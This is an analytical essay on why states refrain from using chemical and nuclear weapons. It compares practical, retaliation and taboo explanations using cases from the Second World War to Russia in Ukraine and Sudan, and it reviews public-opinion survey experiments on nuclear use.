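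Russia denies using chemical weapons. Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a fake channel that no longer exists, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted*. He also accuses Ukraine of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In May 2024 the OPCW judged both sides' accusations insufficiently substantiated. In July 2025 Russia asked for a technical visit of its own, but in March 2026 it was still discussing the terms with the OPCW.

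Western governments also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin. The United States did so in May 2024, and Korczynski (2026), speaking for Germany in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, said that Dutch and German intelligence agencies had established it too. The OPCW's three visits confirmed only CS, so the claim depends on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. If the claim is true, Russia has gone beyond irritants to a chemical that can kill.

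### Why irritants and not nerve agents?

Russia has one of the world's largest armies, but it still has a tactical reason to break the treaty by using tear gas on a static front. The gas drives soldiers out of a dugout or trench, and drones or artillery then kill them in the open. The United States used CS in much the same way in Vietnam. Russia therefore looks like the intermediate case that Devereaux's critics had in mind, a well-armed force that is stuck and finds some use for gas.

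Explosives cause most of the deaths in Ukraine. By November 2024, Ukraine had recorded more than 4,600 incidents of gas use and attributed at least three deaths to gas. Infantrymen told the Kyiv Independent that bombs, shells and drones worried them more than gas did. Many had only poor Soviet-era masks and did not bother to carry them.

But if Ukrainian soldiers are so badly protected, a nerve agent should work on them even better. Write *C* for the total cost of using a chemical, that is, *R* + *L* + *S*. An army that prefers irritants (*i*) to nerve agents (*n*) must expect

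*V*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ > *V*ₙ − *C*ₙ, which means *C*ₙ − *C*ᵢ > *V*ₙ − *V*ᵢ.

If an irritant is worth 2 units and a nerve agent 5, the drawbacks of using the nerve agent must be at least 3 units greater than those of using the irritant.

Nerve gas may be little more useful to Russia in Ukraine than the weapons it already uses. Ukraine would rush masks and suits to the front after the first attack, and Russian troops would have to enter contaminated trenches themselves. Russia would also need large quantities, and it says it destroyed its stockpile in 2017. It seems to have kept some ability to make such poisons. Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites a British inquiry that held Russia responsible for a death in 2018 from Novichok, a nerve agent. But poisoning one person takes a tiny fraction of the amount needed to supply an army.

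Russia would probably face a much stronger foreign response for using nerve gas than it has for using tear gas. Police forces everywhere own tear gas, few of its victims die, and foreign governments have mostly answered its use with statements and sanctions. Nerve gas has no police use, and a mass killing with it could bring Ukraine more weapons or draw its allies further into the war. I think this difference in response explains more of Russia's choice than any difference in usefulness, though we have no record of Russian leaders weighing the two.

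### Sudan

The evidence about Sudan is thinner. The army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In January 2025 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the army had used chemical weapons at least twice the year before, and the US government made this a formal finding that spring. Two newspaper investigations in September 2026 described a secret programme that tested bombs in the desert, built up a stockpile and then tried to hide the evidence, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026).

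A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two described a military aircraft over the al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, barrel-like objects, strange smells, and about 20 workers with acute breathing trouble. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that the team found credible and consistent evidence that people were exposed to toxic chemicals. The team did not identify the chemical or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. Human Rights Watch says it has strong evidence of chlorine in some attacks.

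Sudan denies the allegations and has set up a national inquiry, which the United States does not accept as a substitute for independent inspectors. The inquiry had not reported when the CWC's members met in November 2026. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that her staff had received no detailed information, and she asked governments with evidence to share it, in confidence if necessary. Sudan's state news agency presented her remark as a sign that the accusers had no proof (allAfrica, *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays*, 2026). But a lack of detailed information is also what one would expect when governments hold secret intelligence and the OPCW cannot open an investigation on its own initiative. The use of chemical weapons in Sudan remains a serious but unconfirmed allegation.

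### What violators have paid

The OPCW's member states elect the 41 members of its Executive Council for two-year terms. Russia lost its seat in 2023 with 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, and lost again in each of the next three years. It received 51 votes in 2025. On 24 November 2026 it received 46, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

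Ukraine calls these defeats a consequence of Russia's chemical attacks, while Tarabrin blames bloc voting and an unfair electoral formula. The timing suggests that many governments were punishing the invasion itself. Russia first lost the seat a year before the OPCW confirmed any CS in Ukraine, and it had already lost its place on the council of the UN's civil aviation agency in 2022. It has received fewer votes as the evidence of gas has grown, so the attacks may also have lost it some support. Russia remains a member of the OPCW and still speaks at its meetings.

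Sudan's departure from the Council may also have been a punishment, as several news reports treated it, since the United States had urged members to elect only states that comply with the treaty. But allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) notes that Rwanda, which nobody accuses of using gas, is leaving the Council's African group at the same time. Sudan remains on the Council, which is examining the allegations against it, until the new term begins in May 2027.

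Sanctions do more harm than a lost seat, at least to a poor country. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that the United States has suspended most aid to Sudan, banned arms sales and begun to oppose international loans to it. The United States and Britain have also sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops and their commander, but Russia was already under such heavy sanctions that a few more probably made little difference.

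Syria has been punished the most for using chemical weapons. The threat of air strikes forced it to give up its declared stockpile. The United States bombed it over chemical attacks in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021 the CWC's members suspended some of its rights under the treaty. The military penalties came from a few governments acting outside the treaty and depended on Syria being too weak to retaliate, so a state with nuclear weapons has much less reason to fear them.

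### Which explanation fits

The victims in all four wars fit the practical account, because gas could still be effective against Iranian volunteers, Kurdish villagers, Syrians in caves and Ukrainian infantrymen without decent masks. Russia fits less easily, since it is neither weak nor short of explosives, but it uses gas to make its explosives more effective.

Practical failure is a weaker explanation for which chemicals governments chose. Before the CWC, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in large quantities. Since then, Syria has mostly used chlorine, the chemical laboratories have confirmed in Ukraine is CS, and the allegations against Sudan centre on chlorine. CWC members may lawfully own both chemicals for civilian or police purposes, so if inspectors find them, their presence alone is not a violation. Chlorine is also cheap and easy to get, which could explain its popularity even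 without the ban. But Syria had over a thousand tonnes of more dangerous agents until it gave them up because of the threat of air strikes and the treaty.

The denials are weaker evidence of the ban's influence than they seem, because governments at war deny many things. In a 2015 BBC interview, Assad also denied that his forces dropped barrel bombs, which no treaty bans by name. Hiding stockpiles from inspectors for years is stronger evidence, because it takes money and effort that a government would not spend unless it expected trouble if the stockpiles were found.

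None of this requires a taboo in the strict sense. When Britain imposed sanctions in October 2024, it noted that Russian forces had openly admitted using chemical weapons in Ukraine, according to Chemistry World. If Ukraine's investigators are right, someone on the Russian side also publicly posted a video of a gas attack. Russian diplomats in The Hague deny what some soldiers apparently see no reason to hide. People behave this way when the penalties for breaking a rule fall mostly on their government.

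## Fear of retaliation

Price and Tannenwald define deterrence as dissuading an adversary from something it would otherwise want to do by threatening it with consequences. Fear of retaliation can therefore explain the absence of gas only where a state would otherwise have wanted to use it.

### When a threat works

In the decision rule, *R* is the expected cost of retaliation. It helps to split it into three parts:

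*R* = *a* × *w* × *D*

Here *a* is the chance that the victim or an ally can retaliate, *w* is the chance that it will choose to if it can, and *D* is the damage retaliation would do to the attacker. Suppose gas would gain an attacker 5 units, while *a* is 0.9, *w* is 0.5 and *D* is 20. Then *R* is 9, which is more than the gain, so the attacker does better to abstain. But if any one of the three is close to zero, so is *R*. For example, *a* is close to zero when the victim has no gas and no allies, and *D* is small when the attacker has good masks and distant cities.

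Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about these numbers, so a bluff can work, but a weapon the attacker has never heard of has no deterrent effect. Retaliation doesn't have to use the same kind of weapon as the attack. A state can answer gas with bombing, and some strategists want AI powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

The mechanism fails if a surprise attack can destroy the victim's weapons, because both sides then have a reason to strike first. It also fails if a leader expects to lose everything anyway and stops caring about *D*. Even when both governments are afraid, an accident can start an exchange that neither wanted.

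### Threats and plans in the Second World War

Britain and Germany exchanged pledges at the start of the war not to use gas first, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). Britain came close to abandoning its pledge in the summer of 1940, when it expected a German invasion and the head of the army, General Sir John Dill, proposed using gas first. The Scottish newspaper The Herald quotes objections from his own officers. The director of home defence replied that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its word, and that retaliation would be "very serious in this overcrowded little island". Dill's chief of staff, Major General Henderson, wrote that some officers would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". The director was weighing consequences, including the risk of retaliation,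 while Henderson's reply is much closer to a taboo in the strict sense.

Prime Minister Winston Churchill took Dill's side, but by late September he had settled on a different rule, quoted in the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940): "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". He wanted the reply to target German civilians too, on the largest scale possible. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, likewise says that the Western Allies would use gas only in response to enemy use.

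President Roosevelt followed the same policy in public. In April 1943 he saw no use in adding to a warning that Churchill had just given Germany, according to Dunn's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1943). Within six weeks he had changed his mind, citing growing evidence of Axis preparations. Papers Past's *Gas Warfare* reproduces his promise of "full and swift retaliation in kind" for an attack on any of the Allies. He also pledged that the United States would not use gas first. The statement was his third warning in twelve months and named munitions centres and seaports as targets, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Gas*. Berlin radio denied that the Axis planned to use gas and accused Roosevelt of preparing an alibi for using it himself, the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported.

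Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than mustard gas, and the Allies did not. Chemists at the company IG Farben had discovered them, and Carnegie Council says Germany kept them secret until it surrendered. But German leaders apparently didn't know they had a monopoly. Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist, said after the war that Hitler had asked him about this in 1943. He had answered that the Allies probably knew of the agents too, because related compounds had appeared in publications and patents. Ambros faced trial for war crimes and had good reason to present himself as a restraining influence. If he told the truth, Germany held back partly out of fear of a weapon its enemies did not have. The Allies could still have retaliated with mustard gas, though, and by 1944 their bombers could reach most German cities.

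Germany was also not ready for chemical warfare. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that when the war began, many of its newest agents were not in a form its forces could deliver. Early victories made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials then ran short. He adds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced the armed forces, so lack of readiness alone does not explain why Germany refrained from using gas.

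Churchill raised the subject again in July 1944, when he asked for a study of using gas on Germany. German flying bombs were hitting London, and he expected larger rockets to follow. The British politician Julian Lewis, in *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013), quotes his reasoning that Germany had refrained from using gas only because it feared retaliation, and that "What is to their detriment is to our advantage." The military staff reported on 26 July that starting a gas war would be counterproductive, a conclusion Lewis says they reached entirely on military grounds. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not take on the parsons and the warriors at the same time.

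Britain's 1944 decision not to use gas does not support Lewis's conclusion that mutual deterrence was the whole reason neither side used it in battle. Legro found that the chiefs of staff, led by the air force, did not want gas to displace high explosive and incendiaries in their bombers, because they considered those weapons well tried and effective. This objection concerned gas's value over the weapons it would replace, and it would have applied even if Germany had been unable to retaliate. Devereaux's ACOUP essay adds that the British thought using gas would lose them support in occupied France. Still, British planners saw a possible use for gas if the Allied advance stalled in Italy or France.

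Even in the last months of the war, when Hitler had little left to lose, German forces gave chemical stocks and factories top priority for scarce transport so that no incident would give the Allies a pretext to retaliate. On 18 April 1945 an accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding area for twenty kilometres. The military command then recommended halting the transfers and telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro also cites another historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks that his officers did not carry out. If so, the restraint held because officers who expected to outlive the regime still had something to fear.

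### Why cities burned while gas stayed in storage

Between the wars, governments singled out gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships as barbarous. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Legro asked why the limit on gas held in the Second World War while the other two failed. Britain and Germany could each retaliate in kind against bombing and submarine attacks, yet both bombed cities and sank merchant ships. The ability to retaliate therefore does not by itself explain why they did not use gas.

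Legro's answer is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. Many British officers had disliked gas in the First World War because it complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into their business. The army's traditional regiments also looked down on technical specialists. The air force had a use for gas but preferred to spend its money on other bombs. When Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding called for mustard gas attacks on Germany in a 1942 draft article, his superiors made him delete the passage.

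German officers had a different reason. They planned to win by fast movement, and chemical munitions would have clogged their supply lines. Using gas in an attack also required central control, but the German system relied on junior commanders to make their own decisions. Legro's account is close to Devereaux's argument about modern armies, except that Legro attributes the low opinion of gas to officers' beliefs and Devereaux to what gas could actually do.

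Legro tested his theory on seven cases in which an accident or provocation could have led to escalation. His theory fits all seven outcomes, while traditional organisation theory, which predicts that every military will push for escalation, fits three. However, Legro decided what each theory predicted, and he did not include fear of retaliation among the rival theories. He studied accidents between states that already wanted limits, so his results don't explain why they wanted them.

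The accidents fit both explanations, because officers would have avoided escalating whether they disliked gas or feared it. In September 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge near Jaslo and killed several Germans. The German command assumed Poland's leaders had not ordered the attack, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using it as propaganda. In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard wounds, but took no action. At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. Legro himself thinks Halder was afraid of starting a gas war.

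British policy towards Japan separates the two explanations a little better. In 1942 the army wanted to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because a British response might lead to gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. But they may have worried that a gas war in Asia would spread to Europe, where London was still exposed.

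Military culture and fear of retaliation probably worked together. The Royal Air Force believed that bombing could win the war, so British leaders accepted that Germany would bomb British cities in return. No major service on either side believed that gas could win the war. When officers expect little benefit from a weapon, even a moderate threat of retaliation is enough to stop them from using it.

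### Ethiopia, China and the limits of protection

In the 1930s, Italy and Japan used gas against countries that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, against people who often had neither protective clothing nor shoes. Carnegie Council cites Soviet estimates that gas caused 15,000 of the 50,000 Ethiopian casualties. The League of Nations imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion but added none over the gas. Japan began using gas in China in 1937, and Carnegie Council puts the toll at at least 2,000 dead and 35,000 injured.

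The same two governments did not use gas systematically against Britain or the United States, which could have retaliated in kind. This comparison is better than one between different countries, because each government had the same weapons and the same leaders in both cases. But it still does not isolate the effect of fear, because British and American soldiers also had masks. Racism may have contributed too. Price and Tannenwald note that Italy defended itself by saying Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation.

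Welles's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Chinese foreign minister asked the United States to threaten Japan with retaliation for gas attacks in eastern China. Roosevelt agreed, and said in his *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* that the United States would treat further use of gas against China as an attack on itself and would answer "in kind and in full measure". Japanese forces used gas in China again, but the United States never carried out the threat. In the formula, *a* and *D* were large, but Japan could reasonably doubt that the United States would start a gas war over attacks on Chinese troops.

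In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, citing Roosevelt's promises, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff for a similar threat. According to Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*, the committee wanted the United States to warn that it would use gas on Germany unless the gassing of Jews stopped. No such warning followed. Lewis says the Nazis gassed Jews because their victims could not hit back. The victims' helplessness meant that the Nazis could murder them without fear of retaliation, but it does not explain why the Nazis wanted to.

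### If gas could have won the war

Devereaux doubts that any power would have passed up gas if it had promised victory, which also counts against fear of retaliation as an explanation. He argues in ACOUP that the states in the Second World War were fighting for survival and had already escalated about as far as they could. With German troops outside Moscow, he finds it hard to imagine either fear of escalation or moral scruples holding Stalin back.

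The evidence about Stalin suggests the opposite. In early 1942, when the Soviet government thought that Germany was preparing to use gas, Stalin asked Churchill for help. Churchill promised that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet forces. Legro reports that this alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who could not verify Soviet claims and feared that the promise would immediately draw Britain into a gas war. Stalin's request shows that he was clearly worried about German gas. The Soviet Union may have refrained from using gas in 1941 because it expected to fare worse than Germany in a gas war.

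Even where gas would have been useful, the harm from retaliation could outweigh the military gain. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces on D-Day, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have made them lose their footing there. Germany had the gas, and the troops on the beach were a crowded target. But German cities, full of civilians, were within range of thousands of Allied bombers. Although gas might have delayed the invasion, Germany would have suffered retaliation for the rest of the war.

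Price and Tannenwald raise a harder objection by asking why fear of gas should have restrained anyone more than fear of firebombing, which killed far more people in the Second World War. They answer that law and stigma had already set gas apart from other weapons. A threat is easier to understand if everyone knows which act will trigger it, and "no gas" is a much clearer line than a limit on the number of bombs. If they are right, fear of retaliation did much to prevent the use of gas, but it depended on a norm to define what each side would retaliate against.

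### Nuclear weapons

Fear of retaliation is a much stronger explanation for nuclear weapons. Masks and suits limit the damage that gas can do, but no comparable protection exists for a city hit by a nuclear bomb. Write *p* for the overall chance of an answer, *a* × *w*. Fear alone is enough to stop an attacker when

*p* × *D* > *V*, which means *p* > *V* / *D*.

In an invented example, a gas attack would gain the attacker 5 units and retaliation would do it 10 units of harm, so the attacker will hold back only if it thinks retaliation is at least 50% likely. If a nuclear attack would gain it 50 units and retaliation would do it 5,000 units of harm, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. A nuclear threat can therefore work even when nobody is sure that the other side would carry it out.

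The main danger is a first strike that destroys the other side's weapons and brings *p* close to zero. Nuclear powers therefore put missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, where some should survive an attack. As long as some would have survived, fear of retaliation can explain, without law or taboo, why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other.

When only one side has nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation explains much less about why they go unused. Nuclear-armed states have often fought opponents without such weapons, and several have lost without using theirs.

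| War | Nuclear state | Opponent | Opponent's nuclear backer | Result for the nuclear state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | North Korea, China | Soviet Union | Stalemate |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States | North Vietnam and allied insurgents | Soviet Union, China | Withdrew; its ally fell in 1975 |
| Middle East, 1973 | Israel | Egypt, Syria | Soviet Union | Recovered after early losses |
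| China–Vietnam, 1979 | China | Vietnam | Soviet Union | Withdrew after about a month |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet Union | Afghan insurgents | United States | Withdrew |
| Falklands, 1982 | Britain | Argentina | None | Won |
| Gulf, 1991 | United States, Britain, France | Iraq | None | Won |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | United States | Taliban | None openly | Withdrew; the Taliban retook power |
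| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia | Ukraine | United States, Britain, France | Failed to take Kyiv in 2022 |

In six of these nine wars, another nuclear power backed the opponent. The Soviet Union had treaties with China in 1950 and Vietnam in 1979, while the United States armed the Afghan insurgents without promising to fight for them. But if a 1% chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to restrain an attacker, even an uncertain ally may do so. Korea is a weaker example than it seems, because the Soviet Union had only a few bombs at the time and could barely reach American cities, although American allies were within easier range. Price and Tannenwald say that fear of retaliation was not a dominant American concern in the first decade after 1945, when the United States also faced crises over Berlin and Taiwan's offshore islands.

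Fear of retaliation does not explain why nuclear weapons went unused in the Falklands, the Gulf and the American war in Afghanistan, but taboo is not the only remaining explanation. Britain and the American-led coalition won quickly with conventional weapons, so a nuclear bomb would have added little, and Afghan insurgents rarely offered a target large enough to justify one. Price and Tannenwald do think a small nuclear weapon could have been effective in the Iraqi desert. They treat the Gulf, like Korea and Vietnam, as evidence of a taboo, but non-use alone does not show that a taboo was the reason.

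Nuclear weapons have not always prevented conventional attacks on the countries that have them. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, and in 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, another nuclear power. Their leaders evidently thought nuclear retaliation was very unlikely. A threat to destroy a country over a limited war is hard to believe, so nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack more reliably than they deter anything else.

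### The cost of staying able to answer

Fear of retaliation discourages states from using a weapon. But because a state can retaliate in kind only if it has the weapon, the same fear encourages states to keep stockpiles, which create dangers of their own.

In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The Allies had sent the bombs in case Germany started a gas war. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, and Legro attributes many of the deaths to contaminated water and air. The Allies censored reports of the disaster. When they realised they could not keep it secret, they prepared a statement repeating that they would use gas only if the enemy used it first.

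After the war, the American and Soviet governments each had to match what the other might have. By 1957 the United States had so much sarin that it turned to a deadlier agent, VX, according to the Carnegie Council. The Soviet Union obtained the formula through its intelligence services and began making VX too. Neither government could safely give up its chemical weapons unilaterally unless it had another way to retaliate. Their nuclear weapons gave them one, which may partly explain why they could later agree to destroy their chemical stocks.

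States without nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute for chemical weapons as a deterrent. Egypt has refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention and cites Israel's nuclear arsenal as its reason. Syria also regarded its chemical weapons as a necessary deterrent against Israel. It never used them on Israel, but it used sarin at Ghouta on its own citizens, who could not retaliate.

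## The nuclear taboo in government decisions and in opinion experiments

Fear of retaliation cannot always explain why nuclear weapons have gone unused. For the cases it cannot explain, Tannenwald points to a taboo that grew out of revulsion at the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The best evidence for or against this taboo comes from what officials said to each other when someone proposed a nuclear strike. Researchers have also begun to ask citizens and officials what they would choose in a hypothetical war.

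### How a taboo is supposed to work

A norm against nuclear weapons can restrain a government even if nobody in it thinks the weapons are wrong. Leaders may expect protests at home, anger among allies and lasting damage to their reputation. These expected losses make up *S*, the stigma term in the decision rule.

A norm can also shape what officials think is possible. Planners rarely draft options they expect a president to reject, and armies don't train for battles they don't expect to fight. As a result, a nuclear weapon may be less useful when war comes than it could have been. American forces were similarly unready for gas warfare in 1942, partly because Roosevelt had disapproved of it.

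The norm is strongest when it becomes part of how leaders see their own country. Price and Tannenwald argue that American leaders came to regard nuclear use as something a civilised nation does not do. An official who thinks this way has no reason to weigh the military benefits of using a bomb.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a critical review of research on non-use, quotes Tannenwald's description of a taboo's "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness". Scholars disagree about how literally to take this. The political scientist Harald Müller insists that a taboo allows no exceptions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery point out that people have a taboo on killing but accept killing in self-defence, so a state might respect a nuclear taboo and still break it to survive.

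T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use". *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) describes his account as rationalist, with leaders holding back because they worry about their reputation and each decision to hold back strengthening the habit. Leaders may also fear setting a precedent that another state will later use against them.

The two accounts make different predictions when the gain from a nuclear strike increases. Suppose a strike would gain a leader 10 units, while the damage to reputation and the dangerous precedent would amount to a loss of 12 units. The leader abstains under either account. If the gain rises to 15, a leader who follows a tradition uses the weapon, while one who observes a strict taboo still refuses, and would do so however large the gain.

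*The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price, 1997) makes a parallel argument about gas. After the First World War, supporters of gas pointed out that it killed a smaller share of its victims than high explosive did. Price thinks they lost the argument partly because people associated gas with poison. The Hague declaration of 1899 had also treated gas as a separate kind of weapon before any army used it on a large scale. This helps explain why gas attracted more stigma than artillery, which killed far more people. It explains less well why armies obeyed the ban, since many of them had masks, could use high explosive instead, and faced an enemy who could retaliate.

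### Korea

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force in late 1950 and drove the American-led army back down the peninsula. On 30 November President Harry Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to argue against using the bomb.

State Department officials had already studied the question that month. Paul Nitze, who ran the department's planning staff, noted that the bomb could destroy massed troops but such targets would seldom appear. He also thought using it might bring the Soviet Union into the war. A colleague expected a backlash against the type of weapon, regardless of the damage it did. He warned that even if atomic bombs achieved only what ordinary bombs could, "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different" (quoted in Goddard and Larkin).

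Truman still kept open the option of using atomic bombs. In April 1951 he transferred nine of them to military custody and sent bombers across the Pacific, in case China or the Soviet Union widened the Korean War.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was keener to use the bomb. In February he told the National Security Council that the area around Kaesong would make a good target for a tactical atomic weapon. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. At the end of March, according to the minutes, the two men agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

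General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, objected on military grounds. He doubted that atomic weapons would do much against troops dug in along a 150-mile front, and he pointed out that the crowded ports of Pusan and Inchon would be ideal targets for an enemy bomb. Eisenhower accepted that good targets were scarce but thought using the bomb would be worth the political damage if it brought a substantial victory. In May the council backed a plan that relied on atomic weapons if the United States had to expand the war. Eisenhower worried most about a Soviet air attack on Japanese cities. The armistice came in July, before he had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

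Tannenwald's account gives most weight to public opinion at home and abroad, and the records show that it mattered. But Eisenhower and Dulles treated the taboo as an obstacle they hoped to remove, which suggests they had not absorbed it themselves. Eisenhower weighed the harm from breaking it against a possible victory, as Paul's account would predict. His administration also had two other reasons not to use nuclear weapons, a shortage of targets and the risk to Japan and the Korean ports, and either might have been enough.

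### Vietnam

President Lyndon Johnson publicly rejected using nuclear weapons before he sent American combat units to Vietnam. In the 1964 election campaign, his opponent, Barry Goldwater, wanted to give commanders more freedom to use small nuclear weapons. Johnson answered that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and stressed that no nation had used one for nineteen years. His answer was partly campaigning, but it also publicly committed him to the tradition of non-use.

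The most thorough military study came from JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon. In 1966 four of them asked what tactical nuclear weapons could achieve in South-East Asia. They concluded that enemy troops moving in small groups under forest cover offered few suitable targets, and that replacing the existing bombing campaign would take thousands of nuclear weapons a year. American forces depended on a small number of large bases and ports, so the United States would have much more to lose than the insurgents if the Soviet Union or China gave them even a few nuclear weapons.

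These stated reasons are entirely military. One of the four scientists, the physicist Freeman Dyson, later recalled that they took up the subject because a well-connected official had alarmed him by remarking that it might be a good idea to use a nuclear weapon now and then, to keep the other side guessing. The scientists wrote the kind of argument they thought would persuade the Pentagon. People with moral objections often have good reason to argue in military terms, so official documents may understate those objections. The scientists' conclusions could still be correct.

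A more serious proposal came in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the American base at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study using nuclear weapons to defend the base, and planning began for moving the weapons to South Vietnam. Johnson ordered the work to stop when he learned of it. He feared a wider war with China, and officials in Washington worried that the press would find out. Westmoreland later wrote that stopping the study had been a mistake, since hardly any civilians lived near the base.

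Khe Sanh is better evidence for stigma than the JASON study is, because the commander in Vietnam thought he had a target and saw little risk to civilians. However, Johnson's fear of China was a separate reason not to use nuclear weapons, and American forces held the base with conventional bombing. The officials' fear of the press shows that they expected nuclear planning to be politically damaging even if it never led to an attack.

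Richard Nixon's staff considered nuclear options again in 1969. In a recorded White House conversation in April 1972, Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than the lesser measures under discussion. Kissinger replied that this would be too much. Nixon may only have been blustering, but the idea was evidently not unthinkable to him. He said in a 1985 interview that he had rejected nuclear weapons because the targets he was offered were not military. If that was his real reason, he was following a norm against killing civilians, which would also have applied to a large enough conventional raid.

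### The Gulf War of 1991

Before the war over Kuwait, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked General Colin Powell, the country's most senior officer, to look into nuclear options. Powell wrote in his memoirs that he told Cheney nobody was going to let that genie loose. He had the study done anyway. His staff found that seriously damaging a single armoured division, spread out in the desert, would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell showed Cheney the result and then had it destroyed.

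Powell gave his answer before he had seen any figures, as someone with a taboo in the strict sense would. The figures then provided an ordinary military reason for the same answer. His decision to destroy the study also suggests that he expected trouble if it leaked.

The study is also evidence against Price and Tannenwald's view that a small nuclear weapon could have been effective in the desert. Nuclear weapons' low usefulness is enough to explain why the United States did not use them in this war.

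According to his advisers' recollections, President George H. W. Bush also decided privately that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with gas or germs, although his government let Iraq believe that he might. Stigma could explain his decision, but so could his confidence that conventional forces could punish Iraq severely.

### What the public would accept

Government records cover only a few decisions, and officials knew that others might read what they wrote. Since 2013 researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, in which different people read slightly different versions of the same story. If support for a nuclear strike changes between versions, researchers can attribute the change to the altered detail.

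In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory and asked them to choose between a nuclear strike and a conventional one. Fewer than a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. This fear is the mechanism Paul describes, and it can restrain nuclear use even if nobody finds the weapon repugnant.

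A second experiment, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), used a much larger death toll. It described a choice between a ground war with Iran that would kill another 20,000 Americans and bombing an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it. When the expected toll rose to 2 million, the share who preferred the strike fell to just under half, but approval hardly changed.

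Other respondents could choose a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and about two-thirds preferred it to the ground war. Making the strike nuclear therefore reduced support by roughly ten percentage points, but most of these respondents had no firm objection to killing civilians by either method.

Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reported a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with the French and Americans about equal in between. Across the four countries, people supported a nuclear strike more when it worked better than a conventional one and less when it killed more civilians. Respondents who valued compatriots above foreigners, or who believed strongly in retribution, were more willing to use nuclear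 weapons.

By contrast, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that a sample of Russian citizens would not support even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area, according to Goddard and Larkin. A demonstration would kill nobody, so concern for civilians cannot explain the opposition, but fear of NATO's response could.

Support also depends on what people have just read. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found that support fell when they reminded respondents of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar result with vivid descriptions of what a nuclear blast does. These experiments suggest that many people hold the norm but don't apply it until something reminds them of it. In a real crisis, opponents of a strike would try to remind them, but a president who wanted to strike would argue for it.

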